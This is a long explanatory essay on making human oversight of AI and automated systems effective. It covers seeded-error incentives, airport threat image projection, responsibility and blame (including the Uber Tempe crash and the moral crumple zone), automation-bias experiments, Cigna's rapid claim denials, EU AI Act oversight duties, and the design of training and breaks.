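Yin and colleagues propose seeding errors into a random share ρ of the items and paying a bonus b for each seeded error the overseer corrects. The reward for effort then depends on ρ, which the employer controls, rather than on p. In the simple example, the overseer chooses e = ρb. If 5% of the items contain seeded errors and the bonus is 10, e is again 0.5. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per item, however good the AI is.

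Seeding errors makes it affordable to pay the overseer for effort, but the checking may still cost more than it saves. At an error rate of 1%, the employer pays about 250 in bonuses per 1,000 items and the overseer catches about five real errors, so each one costs about 50. At 0.01%, each costs about 5,000, so checking is worthwhile only if a missed error would do more damage than that. The employer must also pay someone to prepare the seeded errors and remove the ones the overseer misses.

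The bonus can backfire when the overseer only approves or refuses actions. Someone who refuses every request catches every seeded error and earns 0.5 per item with no effort, whereas a careful overseer earns 0.25, less 0.125 for effort. Yin and colleagues mainly consider data labelers, who must supply the right answer to earn the bonus. To remove the incentive to refuse everything, the employer would have to deduct about 0.40 for each sound request the overseer refused.

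Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data with simulated workers who followed the model's formula. It matched the alternatives' statistical precision for roughly 70% to 80% less money. It still did better when the simulated workers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the expected effort. These tests show that the scheme works if people respond to pay roughly as modelled, but they don't test whether real people respond that way.

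Overseers might also learn to recognise seeded errors. If they could always spot them before checking, they would have no reason to check anything else. Partial recognition does less harm. An overseer who underestimates by a fifth the chance that a normal item contains a seeded error chooses an effort of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI really made and people later corrected, because these mistakes don't look artificial. But they include only errors that somebody caught, so the hardest ones to catch are probably missing.

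### Conscience and misjudged AI

Real overseers care about more than pay and effort, but whether their conscience keeps them checking depends on whether they take pride in catching errors or in working carefully. Someone who takes pride in catching errors gets less satisfaction as errors become rarer. If catching one is worth m to them, their effort in the simple example is p × (R + m), which still shrinks with p. Fear of blame fades in the same way if overseers are blamed only for errors that come to light. Pride in careful work does not depend on there being anything to find. If it is worth v per unit of effort, their effort is v + pR, which stays close to v even when p is almost zero.

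The developer who read every line of agent-written code did so because colleagues relied on them to know how it worked, a motive that does not depend on the error rate. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This seems right for people who take pride in catching errors, but it is less obvious for people who take pride in careful work. The claim comes from economic theory rather than from a test of either motive.

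*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some direct evidence that people save effort when the AI's prediction is confident. But its participants also gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Moehring found something similar in a study of hundreds of radiologists, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. The AI outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those with access to it did no better on average than those without. The overseer in the contracting model accepts whatever they do not check, whereas these people also overruled good advice. Paying them for more effort would not necessarily correct that.

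Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the AI should decide the cases it is confident about and people should decide the uncertain ones, with the AI's prediction in front of them. This directs people's effort to the cases where p is highest, which are also the cases where effort is cheaper to motivate. In the earlier invoice example, the AI got 9 of 100 foreign invoices wrong and 1 of 900 domestic ones. An employer who wanted an effort of 0.5 on the foreign invoices alone would pay about 5.6 per correct invoice, or roughly 530 in total, and the overseer would catch 4.5 errors. If the employer wanted the same effort on all 1,000 invoices, without separating foreign from domestic, they would pay nearly 50,000 and the overseer would catch 5 errors.

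The contracting model also assumes that the overseer knows the error rate. In practice, overseers act on their own estimate of it, and many hear only about the errors they catch. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to put into each project. With less effort per project, the worker finishes more projects, but each is less likely to succeed. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a more capable AI raises total output, because each project can safely be given less effort. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI then lowers total output. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. A worker who underrates the AI still produces more as it improves, but output rises more slowly.

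The simple example can produce the same reversal. With R at 5 and an error rate of 10%, an informed overseer catches half the errors, and 5% of the final outputs are wrong. An upgrade then lowers the AI's error rate to 8%. If the overseer knows this, they catch 40% of the errors, and 4.8% of the final outputs are wrong. If the publicity convinces them that the error rate is only 2%, they catch 10% of the errors, and 7.2% of the final outputs are wrong, which is worse than before the upgrade.

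Correcting such beliefs does not always benefit the firm. In Qi and Wang's model, the firm pays for the AI on every project, so even a well-informed worker takes on more projects, with less care for each, than the firm would like. A worker who underrates the AI is more careful, which can partly offset this. Qi and Wang also consider charging workers part of the AI's cost, but the charge must be low enough that workers still use an expensive system. Their results are theoretical, and they do not estimate how often workplaces fall into the range where better AI lowers output.

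### False threats in airport baggage

Airport security has used seeded errors on a large scale. In threat image projection, the system occasionally adds a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was false. If it was, the screener must examine the bag again without the added image, in case it contains a real weapon. One purpose of the added images is to counter the prevalence effect by making threats appear more often. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote Broadbent discussing the efficiency of radar monitors and industrial inspectors in 1964.

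The programme also gives screeners a reason to look. European Union rules require those who score below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they return to the screen. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025).

Buser and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million false threats, which the system added to 2.9% of images. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the false threats had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

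Screeners found the item in 79% of the 1,184 covert tests. Their hit rate on false threats was higher, so a score of 90% on false threats does not mean that a screener catches 90% of real weapons. The 79% is still far above the 13.6% of testers who refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's study. Seeding does not explain the whole difference, because the screeners were trained professionals who usually changed position every 20 minutes and knew what they were looking for. The screening study shows that the scores measure detection reasonably well, but it had no comparison group that worked without false threats, so it does not show how much they improve detection.

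An employer who ties pay to such scores needs enough seeded errors to distinguish skill from luck. Buser and colleagues measure this as reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences in performance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. At this airport, reaching 0.8 required an average of 214 false threats per screener in half a year, and reaching 0.9 required 481. In the last half-year, when most scores were high and therefore close together, no screener saw enough false threats to reach 0.9.

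If overseers of an AI system also needed 214 seeded errors, and 5% of their items contained one, each would have to check about 4,300 items. That would take about nine working days for someone who answers 500 approval prompts a day, but well over a year for someone who reviews ten code changes a day. Bonuses for catching seeded errors may therefore suit action approval better than code review, although a noisy score can still motivate people.

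The scores also leave out false alarms. The airport's system recorded only total counts of the other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those broke minor rules, for example on liquids. Buser and colleagues therefore could not calculate sensitivity or the criterion. The hit rate on false threats rose over the four years, but screeners may have become more skilled, more familiar with the pictures, or readier to flag any bag.

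Some false threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their airport. They judged that 34% had either a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags.

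Flaws that make fake threats easier to spot seem to lower the miss rate only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats at an odd angle to the other contents were easier to find, but they estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Screeners also have to look at an image to notice the flaw, so even an unconvincing threat gives them some reason to check.

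The instant feedback may also mislead screeners who see threats only in tests. When the system shows that a suspicious object was not a test, they may assume that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to continue covert tests with real items.

Screeners may also resent the system. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017), based on two years of fieldwork at an Italian airport, describes how threat image projection can increase workers' resistance. Guards there shared what they knew about the false threats, disputed how managers calculated the scores, and showed one another the warning letters they received for poor results. Managers also wanted the queue to move quickly and passengers to have a pleasant experience, yet a guard who let a prohibited item through to save time could receive a letter. A bonus for catching errors would have to outweigh the pressure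 to keep the queue moving and passengers happy before it made anyone look more carefully.

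## Responsibility and blame

Bonuses and warning letters are two ways to make overseers care about errors. Telling them that they are responsible for the result costs less, but "responsible" can mean four things.

A staff member who oversees a university's AI ranking of applicants has a duty to check the ranking from the day their manager gives them the job. They are morally responsible for an unfair rejection if they deserve blame for it. They feel responsible if they think it was their fault, whether or not it was. They are liable if a court, a regulator or their employer can punish them for it or make them pay.

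An overseer can easily have some of these four kinds of responsibility without the others. Suppose the tool loses one page of an application without any sign, and the university rejects a good applicant as a result. The overseer had a duty to check the ranking but could not have known about the page, so they hardly deserve blame. They may still feel awful, and the applicant would probably sue the university, not them. An overseer who approves every ranking unread deserves blame for the errors they would have caught, but may feel nothing, because nobody tells them about those errors.

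Moral responsibility usually requires knowledge and causal control. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies both conditions to someone overseeing a delivery drone. To be responsible for a crash, the overseer must have understood why the drone was about to crash and how to prevent it, and must have caused or contributed to the crash. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight overlap with these and add self-control.

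Overseers usually fail by doing nothing, which complicates both conditions. Doing nothing contributes to a crash only if some available action would have prevented it. Ignorance excuses an overseer only if they could not reasonably have found out, so it does not excuse someone who missed a warning because they never looked at the screen.

### The drone experiment

Faas and colleagues tested how far people's sense of responsibility depends on having a choice. Their 274 participants each oversaw a simulated drone through ten short videos. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four,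 two or one. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those in every other group. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so two options were enough to restore the feeling of responsibility. Participants with one option also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. The published test statistics imply that the number of options accounted for roughly 36% of the variation in participants' ranks for responsibility, 21% for causing the crash and 7% for knowledge.

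Participants with one option also decided faster and more accurately, as would be expected when the only action left was the right one. People with two options were no more accurate than people with six, even though the AI had removed four wrong answers for them, so accuracy improved only when the AI left no choice. With one option, a person could contribute only by rejecting the AI's selection, which participants across all groups did in fewer than 2% of decisions. The study could have tested whether they were able to reject selections well by having the AI sometimes leave only a wrong action.

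Nobody could have saved the drone in the tenth round, so none of the participants met the causal condition for that crash. Yet those with several options felt more responsible for it than those with one, presumably because they thought they had picked the wrong action. An organisation could therefore make its overseers feel responsible by giving them options that change nothing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against this, and Sterz and colleagues describe the same trick with a button that nobody responds to.

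The paper contradicts itself about whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. Its abstract states that their judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference (H = 11.35, p < .01), with the one-option and six-option groups differing. The effect was small, explaining about 4% of the variation, which may be why the abstract does not mention it. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

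The study measured the feelings of people who had probably never overseen a drone and had nothing at stake. Its main question was also ambiguous, because someone can agree that they were "responsible" for a crash and mean only that they pressed the button. Still, the result fits an earlier warning by Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, that accountability could erode if computer systems weaken their users' sense of being moral agents.

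### The moral crumple zone

An overseer can also take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame and the technology is protected. The argument has four steps:

1. An organisation or a law makes one person responsible for a system.
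2. Control over the system is spread among its software, designers, managers and regulators, so that person lacks some of the knowledge or control needed to prevent a failure.
3. After a failure, the press, the public and sometimes official investigators concentrate on the person closest to it.
4. That person therefore takes more of the blame than their control warrants, and the designers and managers take less.

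Aviation illustrates the first two steps. A US federal rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and it has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over much of the flying. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the handover then goes wrong, as it did on Air France flight 447, the autopilot has still met that standard, so only the pilot can be found to have failed.

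For the third step, Elish describes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water drained away and part of the reactor core melted. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

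Blame does not always fall on the operator. In six known accidents in the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. Technicians had typed the commands, but news reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones are therefore most likely to form right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly.

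Elish's evidence is a few well-known accidents and the news coverage of them, which shows that blame can fall this way but not how often it does. The fourth step is the hardest to establish because it depends on how much blame the person deserves. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, did turn off the pumps. Elish writes about how people perceive blame and explicitly leaves legal liability aside.

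An organisation may benefit from naming an overseer even if nothing goes wrong. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, people are more willing to accept an AI system when a human is involved, partly because the human's presence suggests that someone can be held accountable. Even a purely symbolic role can have this effect.

One objection to Elish's argument is that overseers accept the role knowingly. A radiologist or test driver chooses the job, is paid for it, and can refuse a task or report a problem to a manager. On this view, overseers who stay silent cannot complain about being blamed if something goes wrong.

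This is a good objection when the overseer knows the risks and can really refuse. An engineer who must sign off a bridge can keep it closed by withholding the signature. A reviewer who would lose the job by rejecting too much is not really free to refuse. Agreeing to answer for a system also does not give a person the knowledge or control to prevent its failures. Accepting the role transfers the duty, and perhaps the liability, but moral responsibility for a particular error still depends on whether the overseer could have prevented it. An overseer who knows they cannot do the job and tells nobody deserves some blame for keeping quiet. Their managers deserve blame too if they could see the same problem.

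### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

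Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and her account streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up with about 1 second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber banned phone use under threat of dismissal.

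The driving system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict her path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. By design, it then held off braking for one second without alerting the operator, in case the alarm was false, so the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

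That alert came too late for anyone to respond, but an operator watching the road would not have needed it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Officers driving the same car along the road in the same lighting could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

Uber switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with these systems on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to under 10 mph before the impact in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre that restaged the crash on a test track also found that the car stopped in time or slowed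 substantially.

The second safeguard was another operator. Until about five months before the crash, each car had carried two, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. If a second operator had looked away as often as Vasquez did, and at unrelated moments, both would have been looking away only about 12% of the time. The figure might have been higher if each had relied on the other, or lower because few people would watch television beside a colleague.

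Uber also seldom checked on its operators. Every car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors usually reviewed the video only after someone had reported a violation. From April 2017 to February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched Vasquez's videos before the crash. The company had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

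The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB identifies causes but does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

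Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). The felony could become a misdemeanour once she completed probation, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

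The case fits Elish's argument only in part. Within days, Tempe's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and charges against the operator were possible. The NTSB's full account of the company's failures came 20 months later. That is the pattern Elish describes. But Vasquez did not lack knowledge or control in the way the operators at Three Mile Island did. She knew the rule about phones, and she could have seen Herzberg by looking up.

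The operator deserved some of the blame, but that does not reduce Uber's share. Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had been watching the road or if Volvo's automatic braking had been on, and perhaps if a second operator had been in the car. The operator's inattention was therefore not the only cause of the crash.

Uber was also better placed than the operator to foresee the crash. An operator decides only whether to watch the road on a given night, but Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone and had already caught 18 people using their phones, so it could be fairly sure that some operators would look away at a bad moment. NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash predictable except for its exact time and place. He also saw complacency in the company's decision to drop the second operator because things were going well.

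### Does accountability make people check?

People who expect to answer for their work may check it more carefully. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in experiments on automation bias.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a study in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer that told them when to act. The computer was right 94% of the time. The researchers had told the students using it that it could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate. Those students still missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events the computer failed to mention, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions. Overall, the students with the computer still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events compared with 84 for those without it.

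In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability with two groups of participants and reported less bias among those who saw themselves as accountable. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among people held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

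In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, those who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

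The two sets of results may be compatible. A student in a laboratory normally answers to nobody, so being told to justify their performance is a real change. Airline pilots already answer to their employer, the regulator and their passengers, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Most overseers of AI systems are probably more like the pilots. The link among pilots between feeling accountable and checking is weaker evidence than the experiments with students, because the researchers looked for it afterwards and did not control who felt accountable, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

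Little direct evidence has appeared since. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, writes that the 2000 experiment and a 2017 experiment by Shah and Bliss showed that accountability can raise performance, but notes that there is little research on accountability in people's work with automation. The drone experiment does not fill this gap, because the group that felt least responsible was also the most accurate, and its accuracy came from the AI.

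### Answering for the checking or for the result

An employer can hold overseers accountable for outcomes (whether errors got through) or for process (how they checked). Outcomes are a poor guide to effort when errors are rare, which is also why paying for correct outputs is a poor incentive. Suppose one output in 1,000 is wrong and each overseer handles 100. An overseer who checks nothing has a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 98% for one who catches 80% of errors. Most of the overseers with clean records could be checking nothing without the employer knowing.

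Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times in automated mode, had never received a reprimand, and had won an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. If she had watched her phone on earlier trips, that record would not have shown it, but a supervisor would have seen it in a few minutes of video from one of those trips.

The threat of dismissal evidently did not stop her, probably because the company rarely checked. A severe penalty does little if the chance of detection is close to zero. After the crash, Uber returned to two operators and installed a camera system. If the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to their supervisor. Uber told the NTSB that it uses the system for coaching. This makes operators accountable for how they watch the road while there is still time to correct it.

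People held accountable for their process may do only what the person checking can see. A camera can record where a driver's eyes are pointing, but some of Volvo's drivers crashed while looking at the object they hit. Asking code reviewers what they tested reveals more about the work they did, although they could still have the agent write the answer.

### What blame can make worse

Fear of blame can change an overseer's criterion as well as their effort. The middle overseer in the first section's table caught 8 of 10 errors with 50 false alarms, which was the right balance if a miss was about 36 times as bad as a false alarm. If the employer punishes misses so harshly that a miss feels 270 times as bad as a false alarm to the overseer, their best response is to object as readily as the overseer in the table's first row, who caught 9.5 errors with 198 false alarms. The employer gets one or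 two more errors caught and 148 more objections to correct work. This is defensive overriding, and it can leave an organisation worse off than before if someone has to redo everything the overseer rejects.

Blame can also push people the other way. If a doctor who overrules an AI system has to justify the decision, and a doctor who follows it does not, following it is safer for the doctor even when they have doubts. Which way an overseer leans depends on which mistakes their organisation notices. To avoid pushing overseers either way, the organisation would also have to ask for reasons for some acceptances.

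Accountability probably also adds stress, although none of these experiments establishes how much. The stress may help a bored overseer stay alert but harm one who already has too much to check, because worrying takes attention away from the review.

People who fear punishment are also likely to hide mistakes. Uber encouraged its operators to report their own violations, but an operator who admitted to using a phone could lose their job. A company in that position learns about violations from other operators, cameras or crashes instead.

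## The organisation: authority, time, training and job design

An employer whose overseers miss errors can train, warn or replace them, but the way the job is arranged often matters as much as who does it. For example, the ten British breast-screening readers described earlier missed far more of the same cancers with an AI system's marks on the screen than when they read the scans unaided.

### One second per claim

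Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, gave its doctors almost no time to oversee its claims system, PxDx. The system checks each claim against a list of the tests the company accepts for each illness. If the test isn't listed for the patient's diagnosis, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

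That is about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 claims. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors did not see patients' records and signed the denials in batches of 50. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors for the two months.

Cigna had a financial reason to avoid having a doctor read each file. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so the company had often paid the claim instead. In 2014 it estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. That saving would disappear if a doctor had to read each file. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

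One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer read the same records and found the test necessary because it had confirmed a deficiency. Even with time to look, a reviewer can judge badly, as the second doctor did. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so the doctors who signed the denials would have heard about few of their mistakes.

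Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happened after treatment, so no patient went without care.

After the report, the chair of a US House committee wrote to Cigna and, according to ProPublica, suggested that policyholders were paying for care their insurance should have covered. She cited a reversal rate of about 80%, but this was indirect evidence because it concerned requests for approval before treatment. Patients sued in California in July 2023. In their summary in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used the algorithm to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review.

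The judge rejected some claims as too late and found that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The rest of the case continued. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, so whether a one-second signature counts as a review may not be settled before then.

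### What the AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for oversight that are meant to rule out empty roles. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in such a way that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
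- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out a separate duty for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

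Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, so an organisation cannot escape these rules by adding a person. An overseer also cannot make up for a bad system, because Article 14 assigns to oversight the risks that remain after the act's other requirements are applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity.

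None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending law adopted in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as sifting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems already in use by then fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid these duties.

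The two articles set no minimum time per case, maximum caseload, shift length or share of errors that overseers must catch. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Neither article protects overseers from being penalised for overruling the system. The five abilities listed in Article 14 all concern the system, so they do not guarantee that the overseer will see the affected person's file.

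A European insurer that copied Cigna's arrangement could point to qualified doctors, a training course and a button for rejecting the system's output. A regulator could reply that a doctor with one second per claim lacks the "necessary support". That seems right, but the act sets no minimum review time.

A fixed review time would be hard to write into law. The EDPS points out that an overseer needs less time to confirm that a picture shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. Lawmakers could instead require each deployer to measure how long a careful review takes and show that it has enough staff to allow that time.

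### Authority to overrule and to stop

Overseers have real authority only if they can overrule the system without suffering for it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers feared scrutiny from higher authorities and discouraged or even prohibited changes, which made it safer for advisers to leave a person in the wrong category than to correct it.

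Stopping a whole system is a bigger decision, because a stop costs something even when it is justified. If a stop prevents the loss, it is worthwhile when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of a real fault, L is the loss the fault would cause and C is the cost of the stop. Suppose that halting a system for an hour costs $2,000 and a fault would cost $50,000. The overseer should then stop the system whenever the chance of a fault is above 4%. Close to that threshold, about 24 of every 25 stops will turn out to have been unnecessary.

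A manager who demands an explanation after every needless stop will teach overseers to wait until they are nearly certain. It would be better to review stops together, perhaps once a quarter, and ask whether the overall number was reasonable. The Polish case supports the general point about penalties, but it does not show how many more errors the advisers would have caught if their managers had welcomed corrections, because it had no comparison group of offices where managers did.

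### Time and quotas

Overseers who lack the time to find errors often also have a quota, which is a separate problem because it gives them a reason not to look.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their tax records and issued debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. In its view, staff had the power and understanding to override the system, but management's targets did not encourage them to protect claimants. Giving staff more time per case would have helped little while those targets remained.

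An organisation can work out how much reviewing time it needs by timing careful reviews, including difficult ones. If 600 cases arrive each day and a careful review takes 6 minutes, the work takes 60 hours, or ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day reviewing. Three reviewers could check 180 cases carefully, or all 600 at 1.8 minutes each. Many organisations probably end up doing the latter without having chosen to.

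There is little good evidence on how much a review improves when the reviewer has more time. The programmers who fixed silent defects took longer than those who missed them, but part of the extra time went into the repair.

### Domain experts or oversight specialists

Organisations can assign oversight to domain experts, who know the work the system does, or to specialists trained to detect AI failures. Domain knowledge helps with single cases, as it did for the advanced programmers faced with silent defects and the very experienced radiologists given wrong suggestions.

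Specialists are better placed to see patterns. A welfare adviser who handles 20 claims a week may dismiss one odd refusal, while a specialist who looks at all the refusals in the region can see that they have doubled for people with two part-time jobs. Airport baggage screeners show that people can become good at detection when it is their whole job and they get regular feedback. But no study described here compares specialists with domain experts on the same AI system. It may make sense for specialists to find the suspicious cases and experts to judge them.

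Overseers with relevant expertise may still put their organisation's interests before fairness. EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and the professionals tended to put the company's interests before fairness. An organisation that wants its overseers to protect applicants may therefore need to tell them so, and to have them report to someone other than the manager who has to fill the posts.

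### Training on real failures

Training should show overseers cases in which the system was wrong. EDPS recommends this and cites research showing that experiencing failures directly during training can reduce automation bias. The finding appears to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent such bias. The explanation may be that being told about failures differs from experiencing one. Volvo's drivers had received explicit instructions about their system's limits, but then watched it work without trouble for 30 minutes.

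The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly, and two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS attributes the pilots' difficulty in overriding the software partly to limited transparency and inadequate training. Better incentives would not have helped the pilots, because their own lives were already at stake.

Training also has to tell overseers which mistakes matter more, or each will choose their own criterion. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers used a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. EDPS reports that they often had too little training to interpret the scores and were unsure how to use them in their decisions.

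Training goes out of date when the supplier changes the system. If an update removes the faults that overseers have learned to look for and introduces others, their confidence in the system will be based on the old version. An organisation could collect examples of new failures after each update, starting with the ones its own overseers have caught.

### Rotation and breaks

Breaks have some of the oldest evidence behind them. Mackworth's watchers recovered fully after half an hour's rest. May Mobility's rule of a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of remote assistance raises the number of staff needed by only about 13%. Alternating half-hours of watching and rest would double the number, unless people did other useful work between watches. That work should probably be unlike watching, such as answering letters, because similar work may draw on the same attention.

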